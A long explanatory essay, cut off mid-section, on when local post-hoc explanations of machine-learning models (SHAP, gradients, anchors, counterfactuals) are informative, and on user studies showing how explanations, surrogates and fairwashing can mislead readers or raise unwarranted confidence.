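A lender that keeps a complex model can still explain one decision at a time. The complexity gap theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns explanations of the whole model. But people given a local explanation tend to draw conclusions about other cases. A doctor who sees that blood pressure contributed heavily to a patient's risk score may expect the score to fall if treatment lowers the pressure. An applicant who reads that she would have been approved with less debt may assume this still holds if her income changes slightly before she reapplies.

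Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that most popular explanation methods support no certain conclusion about cases other than the one explained, unless the reader already knows that the model is simple. They revised the paper in November 2026 under the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

### What the reader can rule out

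The framework represents the reader's background knowledge as a class of functions, meaning all the models the reader considers possible. The prediction rules out every model that would have given this input a different output. The explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have received a different explanation. An explanation is informative to the extent that it narrows the class further than the prediction alone.

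Suppose Ana knows only that the lender applies some rule to four yes/no features. A rule can approve or deny each of the 16 possible applicants, so there are 2^16 possible rules.

| What Ana knows | Rules still possible |
| --- | --- |
| Only the four features | 65,536 |
| The model denied her | 32,768 |
| The model denied her but would have approved her with low debt | 16,384 |
| The model denies everyone with high debt and a past default, including her | 4,096 |

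Ana can infer the decision for one other kind of applicant from the counterfactual in the third row, and for three from the anchor in the fourth row. She can't infer anything about the rest. If she also knew that a good feature never hurts an applicant, she could infer from the counterfactual that Ben gets a loan, because he has every good feature Ana would have with low debt, plus a clean record.

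Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model that the prediction left open. This is a weak requirement when features such as income can take any value. In their example, a decision tree with at most three levels of splits has a constant output within each region, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A reader who learns that the slope is zero at some input can rule out trees with a split exactly there. But moving the split by a small enough amount gives a tree that the reader can't rule out and that has the same outputs on any finite list of other inputs.

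Suppose we draw some inputs at random and list every pattern of outputs that the models consistent with the prediction could produce on them. An explanation is informative if it has a nonzero chance of removing a pattern from the list, and uninformative if it almost surely removes none. A method is fully uninformative if its explanations almost surely remove none, however many inputs we draw.

By this definition, Ana's counterfactual is informative, because a randomly drawn applicant has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the one it describes. If income and debt were measured on a continuous scale, that chance would be zero.

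### Results for four methods

Günther and colleagues study SHAP, anchors, counterfactuals and gradients. A gradient lists how steeply the model's score rises or falls as each feature increases, and LIME's weights approximate it. In the table, a differentiable function has a slope at every point, and curvature is how fast the slope changes.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows a limit on |
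| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited slope | Slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | The tree's depth |
| Anchor that allows exceptions | Any decision tree | The tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any differentiable function or decision tree | The tree's depth; or slope, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |

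A SHAP explanation doesn't show how the output would change for nearby inputs, even when the model adds up a separate function of each feature. SHAP then recovers exactly how much each feature contributed to the output, but if each function can be a tree of any depth, an income of $50,000 may contribute a lot and an income of $50,001 nothing. An explainable boosting machine avoids this problem when its developer shows the reader the whole curve for income.

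Anchors and counterfactuals are informative even for complex models, because each shows the model's decision for a whole region of inputs. If an anchor has no exceptions, everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is the nearest possible one, everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant.

Counterfactuals and anchors are both hard to produce. Programs that search for counterfactuals generally use shortcuts that don't guarantee finding the nearest one. An anchor that lists all of an applicant's features has no exceptions, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes, but it covers only identical applicants. The same paper cites proofs that computing guaranteed rule explanations is hard, in the worst case, for random forests and neural networks.

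### Why a slope can be uninformative

The proof for gradients shows how a model can match an explanation at one point and do anything elsewhere:

1. Let f be the lender's model and x the applicant. Take any other differentiable function g that gives x the same score, and any finite list of other applicants.
2. With probability 1, none of the others is identical to x. We can therefore draw a ball around x that is small enough to exclude them all.
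3. Build a new function that equals f in the inner half of the ball and g outside the ball, with a smooth join in between.
4. The new function has the same score and gradient as f at x, so the explanation doesn't rule it out. It also gives everyone on the list the same score as g.
5. Since g could be any function that fits the prediction, every pattern of scores that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

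A limit on slope doesn't block this argument. Suppose g is flat at x but the explanation reports a slope of 0.5. We can add a tiny wave to g near x, such as sin(500t)/1,000, where t is the distance from x. The wave never rises above 0.001, yet its slope at x is exactly 0.5. Its curvature reaches 250, however, so a limit on curvature rules it out.

The argument also works for several explanations, with a separate ball around each explained input. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors do not overlap. Collecting a thousand SHAP explanations therefore does not help an auditor rule out a pattern of outputs on new applicants.

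### A worked example

Suppose the lender's model uses one numerical feature and approves anyone with a score above zero. An applicant scores 0.2, and the explanation gives a slope of 0.5. Unless the model's slope or curvature is limited, an applicant whose feature value is one unit higher could have any score.

Suppose the lender guarantees that the slope always stays between −1 and 1. From the prediction alone, the score for an input one unit higher must lie between 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. Learning the slope at the current input doesn't noticeably narrow this range, because the slope could change abruptly just past that input.

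If the lender also guarantees that curvature is at most 0.1, the slope can change by at most 0.1 over the whole unit. The score one unit higher is then

0.2 + 0.5 ± ½ × 0.1 = 0.65 to 0.75

Both ends are above zero, so the explanation settles the decision, which the prediction alone did not. Other limits on curvature give these ranges:

| Limit on curvature | Range from the prediction alone | Range with the slope |
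| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.8 to 1.2 | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| 10 | −0.8 to 1.2 | −0.69 to 1.19 |
| 1 | −0.8 to 1.2 | 0.20 to 1.08 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 to 1.2 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

With a limit of 10, the explanation is informative by definition but doesn't determine the decision. With a limit of 0.1, it also shows how close the applicant is to a denial, because the score must reach zero somewhere between 0.38 and 0.42 units below the applicant's current value.

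The limits help only readers who know about them. If the lender's model curves gently but the lender never says so, the applicant is in the same position as in the first row. The paper's original title is therefore slightly misleading, because for an explanation to be informative, the model must be simple and the reader must know that it is. However, a reader who already knows that the model is a straight line with a slope of 0.5 learns nothing from being told the slope.

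### Faithful but empty

Every slope in this example is an exact fact about the model, so the uninformative explanations would pass tests of faithfulness. Günther and colleagues give a simpler example, an explanation that repeats the output. "Your score is 0.2" is faithful, but an applicant who has already seen the score learns nothing from it. Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, so they don't measure informativeness, which depends on what the reader already knew. This is much like Miller's requirement that an explanation be news to its listener.

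An informative explanation can still be false as people would read it, even though Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as the stronger requirement. Suppose a faulty program always reports the slope with the wrong sign. A reader who knew about the fault could reverse the sign and recover everything, so the reports are informative under the definition, but they would mislead most readers. The definition also ignores comprehensibility, since it doesn't identify what the information is or how a person could extract it.

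### Certainty and probability

The definition counts only what a reader can rule out for certain. Suppose that, according to an anchor, 95% of applicants with a stable job and no past default get loans. If the model could be any decision tree, the anchor is uninformative by this definition, because the next 100 such applicants could all belong to the other 5%. But if the applicants arrive at random, the probability of this is 0.05^100, so the anchor would be useful to anyone betting on the next decision.

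SHAP explanations also contain information that the definition leaves out. The SHAP values for one applicant add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the model's average score, so anyone who knows the score can work out the average. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, an applicant scores 0.9, and the SHAP values add up to zero. The average score is then also 0.9, which is possible only if at least 90% of applicants score above zero and get loans. An average of exactly 1 would require practically everyone to score 1, and this case is an exception to the theorem for models with capped scores.

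Despite the theorems, Günther and colleagues say that the usual explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research.

### Worst cases and trained models

The negative results depend on functions that change abruptly in tiny regions, and training may rarely produce such functions. Every trained tree has a finite depth, so the positive results apply to it if the reader knows that depth, but those results can be very weak.

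A tree with three levels of splits has at most eight endpoints. An applicant and a counterfactual take up two of them, leaving six. The counterfactual therefore can't rule out any pattern of outputs on six other random applicants, but it can rule out some patterns on seven. With 30 levels, it can't rule out any pattern for a group of fewer than about a billion applicants. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and that their framework doesn't measure how much information an explanation gives.

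Experiments on trained models give mixed results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each feature a number and have two properties. First, the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input.

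For model classes as flexible as typical neural networks, SHAP values provably can't be used to tell reliably whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. In the worst case, any test based on them does no better than guessing. This is because the SHAP value for an applicant's income also depends on how the model treats people with very different incomes. Changing the model for those people can give income any SHAP value without changing how the model behaves near the applicant, so a value of zero doesn't show that income has no effect.

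Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They computed explanations for 20 inputs per dataset and compared them with what happened when they varied a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were quite simple.

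SHAP can therefore fail at this task even when the function isn't contrived. The better results for gradients suggest that some trained models are smooth enough for a slope to be a useful guide, but users can't tell which ones without further information.

Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tabular data, such as loan applications, and leave text and language models to future work. They mention that researchers in computer vision have found gradients easier to read in networks trained to resist small changes to an image. The theorems are consistent with this finding but don't prove it.

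### Explanations that come with guarantees

Developers could disclose limits on the whole model, such as its depth or curvature, or each explanation could come with a guarantee. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a guarantee consisting of a radius and a rate. The explanations for any two inputs within the radius must differ by at most the rate times the distance between the inputs. In the worked example, a radius of 1 and a rate of 0.1 would give the same range of 0.65 to 0.75, even if the model curved sharply beyond that radius. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a guarantee are informative for any smooth model with limited slope.

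Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, is due to speak about the result and the EU's AI Act at a machine-learning conference in Paris on 9 December 2026. In the talk's abstract (NeurIPS, 2026), von Luxburg proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations. For the applicant in the example, such an interpretation might be "If this feature rises by one unit, the model will still approve you."

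A guarantee that a local explanation is accurate must state the radius it covers. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of an input, there is another neighbourhood of the same input where it does badly. Its largest error there is at least as great as the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of the same type could achieve over all inputs. If the explanation can be as complex as the model, that smallest error is zero, so the result sets no limit on accuracy.

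Someone also has to calculate the guarantee, and *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) notes that computing exactly how fast a large network's output can change is intractable. It proposes exact formulas for additive models and tree ensembles. For deep networks, it proposes averaging the explanation over random variations of the input, which limits how fast the explanation can change. But averaging makes an explanation stable even if the model's score changes sharply between the inputs, so this kind of guarantee wouldn't justify the range of 0.65 to 0.75.

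*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that requires only querying the model. It searches for the largest box around an input in which an explanation meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum fidelity. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because no finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike between the points tested. Queries can also replace the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would usually reveal whether a model with limited slope responds to small changes in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

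A guarantee must also specify the explanation method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three networks that classify chest X-rays, all over 99% accurate by a standard measure. InceptionV3's explanations were the most stable under one method for highlighting image regions, while DenseNet201's were under another.

### When stability is the wrong demand

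Sometimes good advice has to change abruptly when the input changes only slightly. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person is much brighter or much darker than the background. The easiest fix is to brighten a person who is slightly brighter than the background and to darken one who is slightly darker.

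Suppose users can change the brightness only enough to reach the nearer limit. The advice then has to switch from "darken" to "brighten" as the person's brightness passes that of the background. Advice that changed gradually would have to pass through "do nothing", which would leave the picture rejected. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for some models, no method can both point every user towards a change that works and vary continuously with the input. Offering several options at once can avoid this problem. Near the switching point, "brighten or darken" is more useful than either instruction alone.

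Local stability also differs from stability under retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features that carry overlapping information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Equally good models may rely more on one or the other, so a ranking that is right about each model has to change from model to model, and always putting income first would be wrong for some of them. They conclude that no ranking can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every feature) all at once. They checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant.

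In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features are interchangeable. This works for claims about which features matter in lending data generally. But a single model denied Ana, so if that model relied on her debt, an average over 24 others would explain her denial less accurately.

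## Why simple explanations persuade even when they are wrong

A lender that explains a denial with a radius, a rate and a list of tied features is more careful than one that names a single reason, but many applicants would prefer the single reason. If researchers compare explanation methods by asking people which explanations they like or trust, the more careful method may score lower.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some faithfulness to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman doesn't use "persuasive" as a criticism, and counts simplification as one of the most common ways of doing this.

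Herman argues, without testing it, that bias can enter when people score explanations. People understand and trust a model more easily when it matches their expectations, so if those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well by matching them. Researchers then publish the best-scoring methods and others build on them, so the bias can grow without anyone intending it.

The loan model shows how it could work. Suppose applicants expect the lender to approve everyone with a clean record and nobody with a past default, which is right about 11 of the 16 applicants. Herman suggests representing the strength of such expectations by a number C between 0 and 1, called "user conviction", and including a penalty for contradicting them. For yes/no decisions, an explanation's score might then be

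total penalty = (applicants it gets wrong) + C × (applicants on whom it contradicts the reader)

The rule "Approve people with a stable job and no past default" gets three applicants wrong and contradicts the reader's expectations about four, so it scores 3 + 4C. Repeating the reader's expectations gets five applicants wrong and contradicts none of those expectations, so it scores 5. If C is above ½, the best explanation with at most two features is therefore the one the reader already believed. The full rule scores 5C, which is never worse than 5, so in this example the reader's expectations are the better choice only when the explanation has to be short.

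Herman wants designers to write down such a term so that they can control it. The other proposal is to first fit the most faithful explanation, perhaps a decision tree with 40 levels, and then cut it to ten levels for the reader. Anyone can then measure how much the cut reduced accuracy.

### The appeal of fewer causes

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how much evidence it takes to move people away from a simple explanation. Students read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% said the single disease was the most satisfying explanation. This was sensible, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one.

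In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both of the other two, roughly ten times the number with the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students chose the single disease.

Across all versions, the students chose as if they had started out believing the simple explanation was four times as likely as the complex one, and then adjusted for the numbers. For example, when the complex explanation was twice as likely, odds of 4 to 1 should fall to 2 to 1, so about two thirds of the students should choose the simple explanation, and 67% did.

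Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memory of the evidence. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease instead of reading totals, and later estimated how common each disease was. When the complex explanation was twice as likely, students who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. The other students estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%.

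The students' preference for the simpler explanation nearly disappeared when Lombrozo told them that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases and 50 had the single disease. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the second experiment. People reading an explanation of a model are usually like the students in the second experiment, because nobody tells them how often the explanation is wrong. This is a good reason to print a surrogate's rate of agreement with the model next to the explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for LIME.

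People don't always prefer simple explanations, however. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. Their preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as in the alien task. It was modest when either one cause or two causes acting together could explain a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

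Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, showed 123 online participants and five industry experts explanations of a reasoning system's conclusions about ships and weather. Participants tended to prefer more complex explanations, as long as these left out low-level logical steps. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common sense or unnecessary background. Blom and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people gave higher ratings to online explanations that were longer and contained more causal mechanisms.

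These results are compatible with Lombrozo's because the tasks differ. Lombrozo's students had to decide which of two explanations was right, and they treated simplicity as a clue. Blom and colleagues' participants compared longer and shorter versions of one correct explanation, and the shorter versions left out links that made the explanation coherent. An applicant reading a lender's brochure is closer to the position of Lombrozo's students, because the brochure could be wrong.

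### Why a sweeping answer feels finished

It is true that high income with low debt is enough for a loan, but this settles the outcome for only four of the 16 applicants, and a careful reader can tell that the other 12 are still open. The rule in the lender's brochure is that only applicants with high income and low debt get a loan. This rule gives an answer for all 16, so it looks more complete, even though it is wrong about three of them.

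Ana can also use the brochure rule to answer any further question about who gets a loan. If she asks about Dev, who has a low income and high debt, she can apply the rule and conclude that the lender denied him. Nothing in the rule suggests that Dev is an exception, so she has no reason to keep asking. Even if she checked the rule against the real decisions for three applicants picked at random, she would have a 51% chance of finding no mistake.

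A short answer can also leave people thinking they understand more than they do. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, observes that most people would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but would struggle to explain it step by step. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named this illusion in 2002, tested it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

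One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people can use the question "How does this work?" to ask for either. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. A loan applicant who learns that low debt helps knows something about what the lender's model does, and may feel that she knows how it decides. Asking her to predict the model's decisions for a few other applicants would reveal the gap in her understanding, much as asking someone to write down how a zip works does.

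These studies were about everyday objects, so applying them to explanations of models is an inference. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow when people get shallow explanations from sources they regard as authoritative, and predicts that easy access to AI answers will make it worse.

People can also appear to benefit from an explanation with no content. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked them to pick the model that would be more accurate on new listings. Each explanation was a bar chart of feature importance, but for one group the researchers chose the features and their importance at random.

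People with random charts picked the better model 54.8% of the time. Those with charts from two kinds of linear model did so 50.9% and 54.2% of the time, and those with SHAP charts 61.6%. On one version of the data, people with random charts were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they ignored the charts and picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten cases in that version. Without this placebo group, a researcher might have credited the linear models' charts with results that people achieved by other means. The experiment measured people's choices, not their trust, so it doesn't show that the random charts persuaded anyone.

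### Surrogates that hide the features that matter

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to mislead law students about a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students most often chose to leave out race and gender and to include previous jail terms and missed court dates.

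They then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. They fitted three surrogates to it. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy the model |
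| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences were very large. The surrogates agreed with the model about equally often, so the agreement rate couldn't be used to tell which ones were misleading. In their written reasons, the students mostly cited whether race and gender appeared. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told them beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the students were evidently misled anyway.

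A surrogate can match a model's predictions while hiding the features the model uses, because other features carry much of the same information. Suppose a lender's model used nationality, and all the foreign applicants, and nobody else, lived in one postcode. A surrogate that used postcode instead would match the model's decision on every applicant but misreport which feature the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani use an example of this kind, in which two features always have the same value, to prove that a surrogate can match a model perfectly and still mislead.

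They also prove a result for features that match less perfectly. It limits how often a surrogate without the forbidden features need disagree with the model:

disagreement ≤ a + 2b + c

Here a is the disagreement of the best surrogate of any kind, b is the disagreement of the best model that avoids the forbidden features, and c is the extra error from describing that model with an acceptable surrogate. If a is 1%, b is 2% and c is 1%, some surrogate leaves out the forbidden features and disagrees with the model at most 6% of the time. The proof assumes that readers will trust a model if its surrogate includes the features they want, leaves out those they object to, and agrees with the model often enough. The experiment suggests that the students decided in roughly this way.

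Researchers call the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair "fairwashing". The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes discriminatory models for which the explanation methods LIME and SHAP consistently report fair-looking reasons. It also cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when anyone can see a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. Counterfactual explanations also allow fairwashing, because a decision often has more than one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that whoever provides them can often choose one that avoids a sensitive feature.

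That paper also describes a possible check, comparing a surrogate's agreement rate across groups of people. The lender's brochure rule, for instance, agrees with the loan model on all eight applicants with a past default but on only five of the eight without one. But an imperfect surrogate usually agrees with the model more often for some groups than others, even when nobody is hiding anything. The check would also miss the surrogate based on postcodes, which agrees with the model on every applicant.

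An explanation can also lower people's trust in a model by revealing its bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including LIME, SHAP and anchors, with non-experts looking at biased models. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias, so low trust can be a sign that an explanation worked.

An explanation can be detailed and true and still mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates, with varying amounts of true but unhelpful information. The shortest version gave the candidate's profile, the prediction and the name of the university that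 had developed the model. The longest added accuracy statistics, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

People who saw the largest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than those who saw the smallest version. One of the added facts was that the model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everybody would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. In the group with the least information, 43% reported a problem involving race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule.

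The shortest explanation of this model, "It fails Black men and passes everyone else," is also the most accurate, so shortening an explanation isn't what makes it misleading. The bail surrogates and the bar-exam display misled people because their designers left out the facts that would have made people object. The designers of the bar-exam display did this while adding information.

### More confidence, but no better decisions

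The designers in those experiments meant to mislead people, but explanations can also raise people's confidence when nobody intends to mislead them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people use AI answers to hard questions. The first two used visual puzzles in which a person works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel.

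In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap of influential parts of the image or a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025. Each time, they also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
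| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation also didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. On puzzles where a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it may have come from looking at the puzzle again, since no group answered a third time without an explanation.

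In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups each worked on ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each option. The researchers picked six puzzles that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. This let them measure error recovery, which is how often a person rejects a wrong AI answer and gives the right one.

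Students who worked alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among the supported groups were not significant, and always copying the AI would have scored 60%. When the AI was wrong, students with text explanations recovered from the error in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), while those with probabilities did so in 30 of 80 (37.5%). A test of all four supported groups fell just short of significance (p = .055). The text and the probabilities also came from different models, which may have made different kinds of mistakes, so this is only weak evidence that text explanations hide errors.

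A larger experiment also found that explanations led people to follow an AI more without improving their decisions. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three quarters also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

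The explanations didn't significantly change how often people were right. They made people follow the AI more often, but the increase was at least as large for its wrong predictions as for its right ones, so the extra errors could cancel out the extra correct answers.

Marusich and colleagues found that only neutral explanations led to a clearly significant increase in how much people followed the AI, compared with showing the prediction alone. An explanation can thus make people more willing to follow an AI even if its writer isn't trying to persuade them. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the style became more persuasive, but the effect seemed to weaken when the style was extremely persuasive, possibly because people found those explanations unconvincing. Those explanations also slowed people down.

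### When readers can check the explanation

A defender of explanations can reply that these experiments gave people explanations they couldn't easily check. Nobody can tell from a table of facts whether a particular student passed a class. People can solve the visual puzzles, but to check a written explanation of one, they have to turn the words back into shapes.

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment supports this reply. They gave 80 students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Both the questions and the explanations were in words. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six questions and wrong on four. Some students saw explanations written by human experts.

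| Support | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were better both at accepting its right answers and at rejecting its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the 60% they could have scored by copying the AI. They were more accurate than every other group, and the differences were highly statistically significant. The evidence on correcting the AI's errors is less clear, because the paper prints identical test statistics for this and for accuracy, and one of them may be a copying mistake. Even this group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

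The reply doesn't explain everything in the table. Students could also check the experts' explanations against the question, but these helped much less. Cohen and colleagues also changed several things between the puzzles and the LSAT questions, including the AI model and the quality of its explanations. They note that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would have made its probabilities a poor guide. The experiments therefore can't show that being able to check the explanations caused the difference in results.

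People may not choose the explanations that are easiest to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors in reasoning by GPT-5, some of which the researchers had altered to contain exactly one mistake. Whether such reasoning describes how the model reached its answer is a separate question. The three most popular formats were plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems.

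| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the mistake in altered reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

More people preferred the plan than the plain steps, although the plan did worse on both tests. People most often named the subproblems as the best format for locating errors, but this format produced the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not necessarily the ones that perform best.

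The data support a more cautious version of this claim. The gap between 26% and 22% is two people, and the false-alarm rates differ by only a handful of judgments, because each person judged each format once in the error task. People who looked for errors in the subproblems also found nearly all of them, so preferring that format was not a bad choice. The clearest result is that the most popular format was much worse than plain steps for finding mistakes, so designers shouldn't choose a format by popularity alone.

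Lim and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people bother to verify only when it takes little effort. This is a reasonable reading of the results so far, but it concerns checking the AI's answer. A student can check an LSAT argument and learn whether the answer is right without learning whether the AI reached it that way. Ana already knows that the lender denied her and wants to know why. She can't check the lender's explanation just by reading it more carefully. She would need to see the model's rules or test how it decides on changed versions of her application.

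Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the six law students who had not taken part in their main experiment. These students could explore several explanations of the bail model and ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six would have trusted the model, compared with 88% of those who saw the most misleading surrogate. Six people are too few to establish how well this remedy works, and the remedy depends on readers knowing which questions to ask.

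## How detailed explanations overload their readers

More detail can fix an explanation that leaves out too much, but it also takes more effort to read. Past some point, it makes people worse at the task they are trying to do, which researchers call overload. A reader who finds a long explanation tiring but still does better with it than with a short one isn't overloaded.

### Memory and attention

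Cognitive load theory, which psychologists use to study learning, starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) explain in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* that, in this theory, difficulty depends on how many pieces of information a person has to consider together, not only on the total number. Two texts of the same length can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. The theory also separates the difficulty of the material itself from the avoidable difficulty that poor presentation adds.

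Suppose the lender gives Ana a table showing its decision for each of the 16 possible applicants. The table is much longer than the loan rule, but she can confirm her denial by reading one row. To find out which single change would get her a loan, she has to compare that row with four others, so she must keep more of the table in mind.

Attention is limited too, and a person studying one part of a screen may miss something in another. Suppose a clerk enters an applicant's income as $900,000 instead of $90,000. A loan officer who sees only the application and the model's decision may notice the odd figure. If the screen also shows how the model weighs each feature, the officer may check the model's arithmetic, which is correct, and miss the clerk's mistake. This can happen even if the officer can easily remember everything on the screen.

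### The apartment-price experiments

The largest test of this idea comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments had sold for, with help from a model. The simpler of the two models used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

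price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

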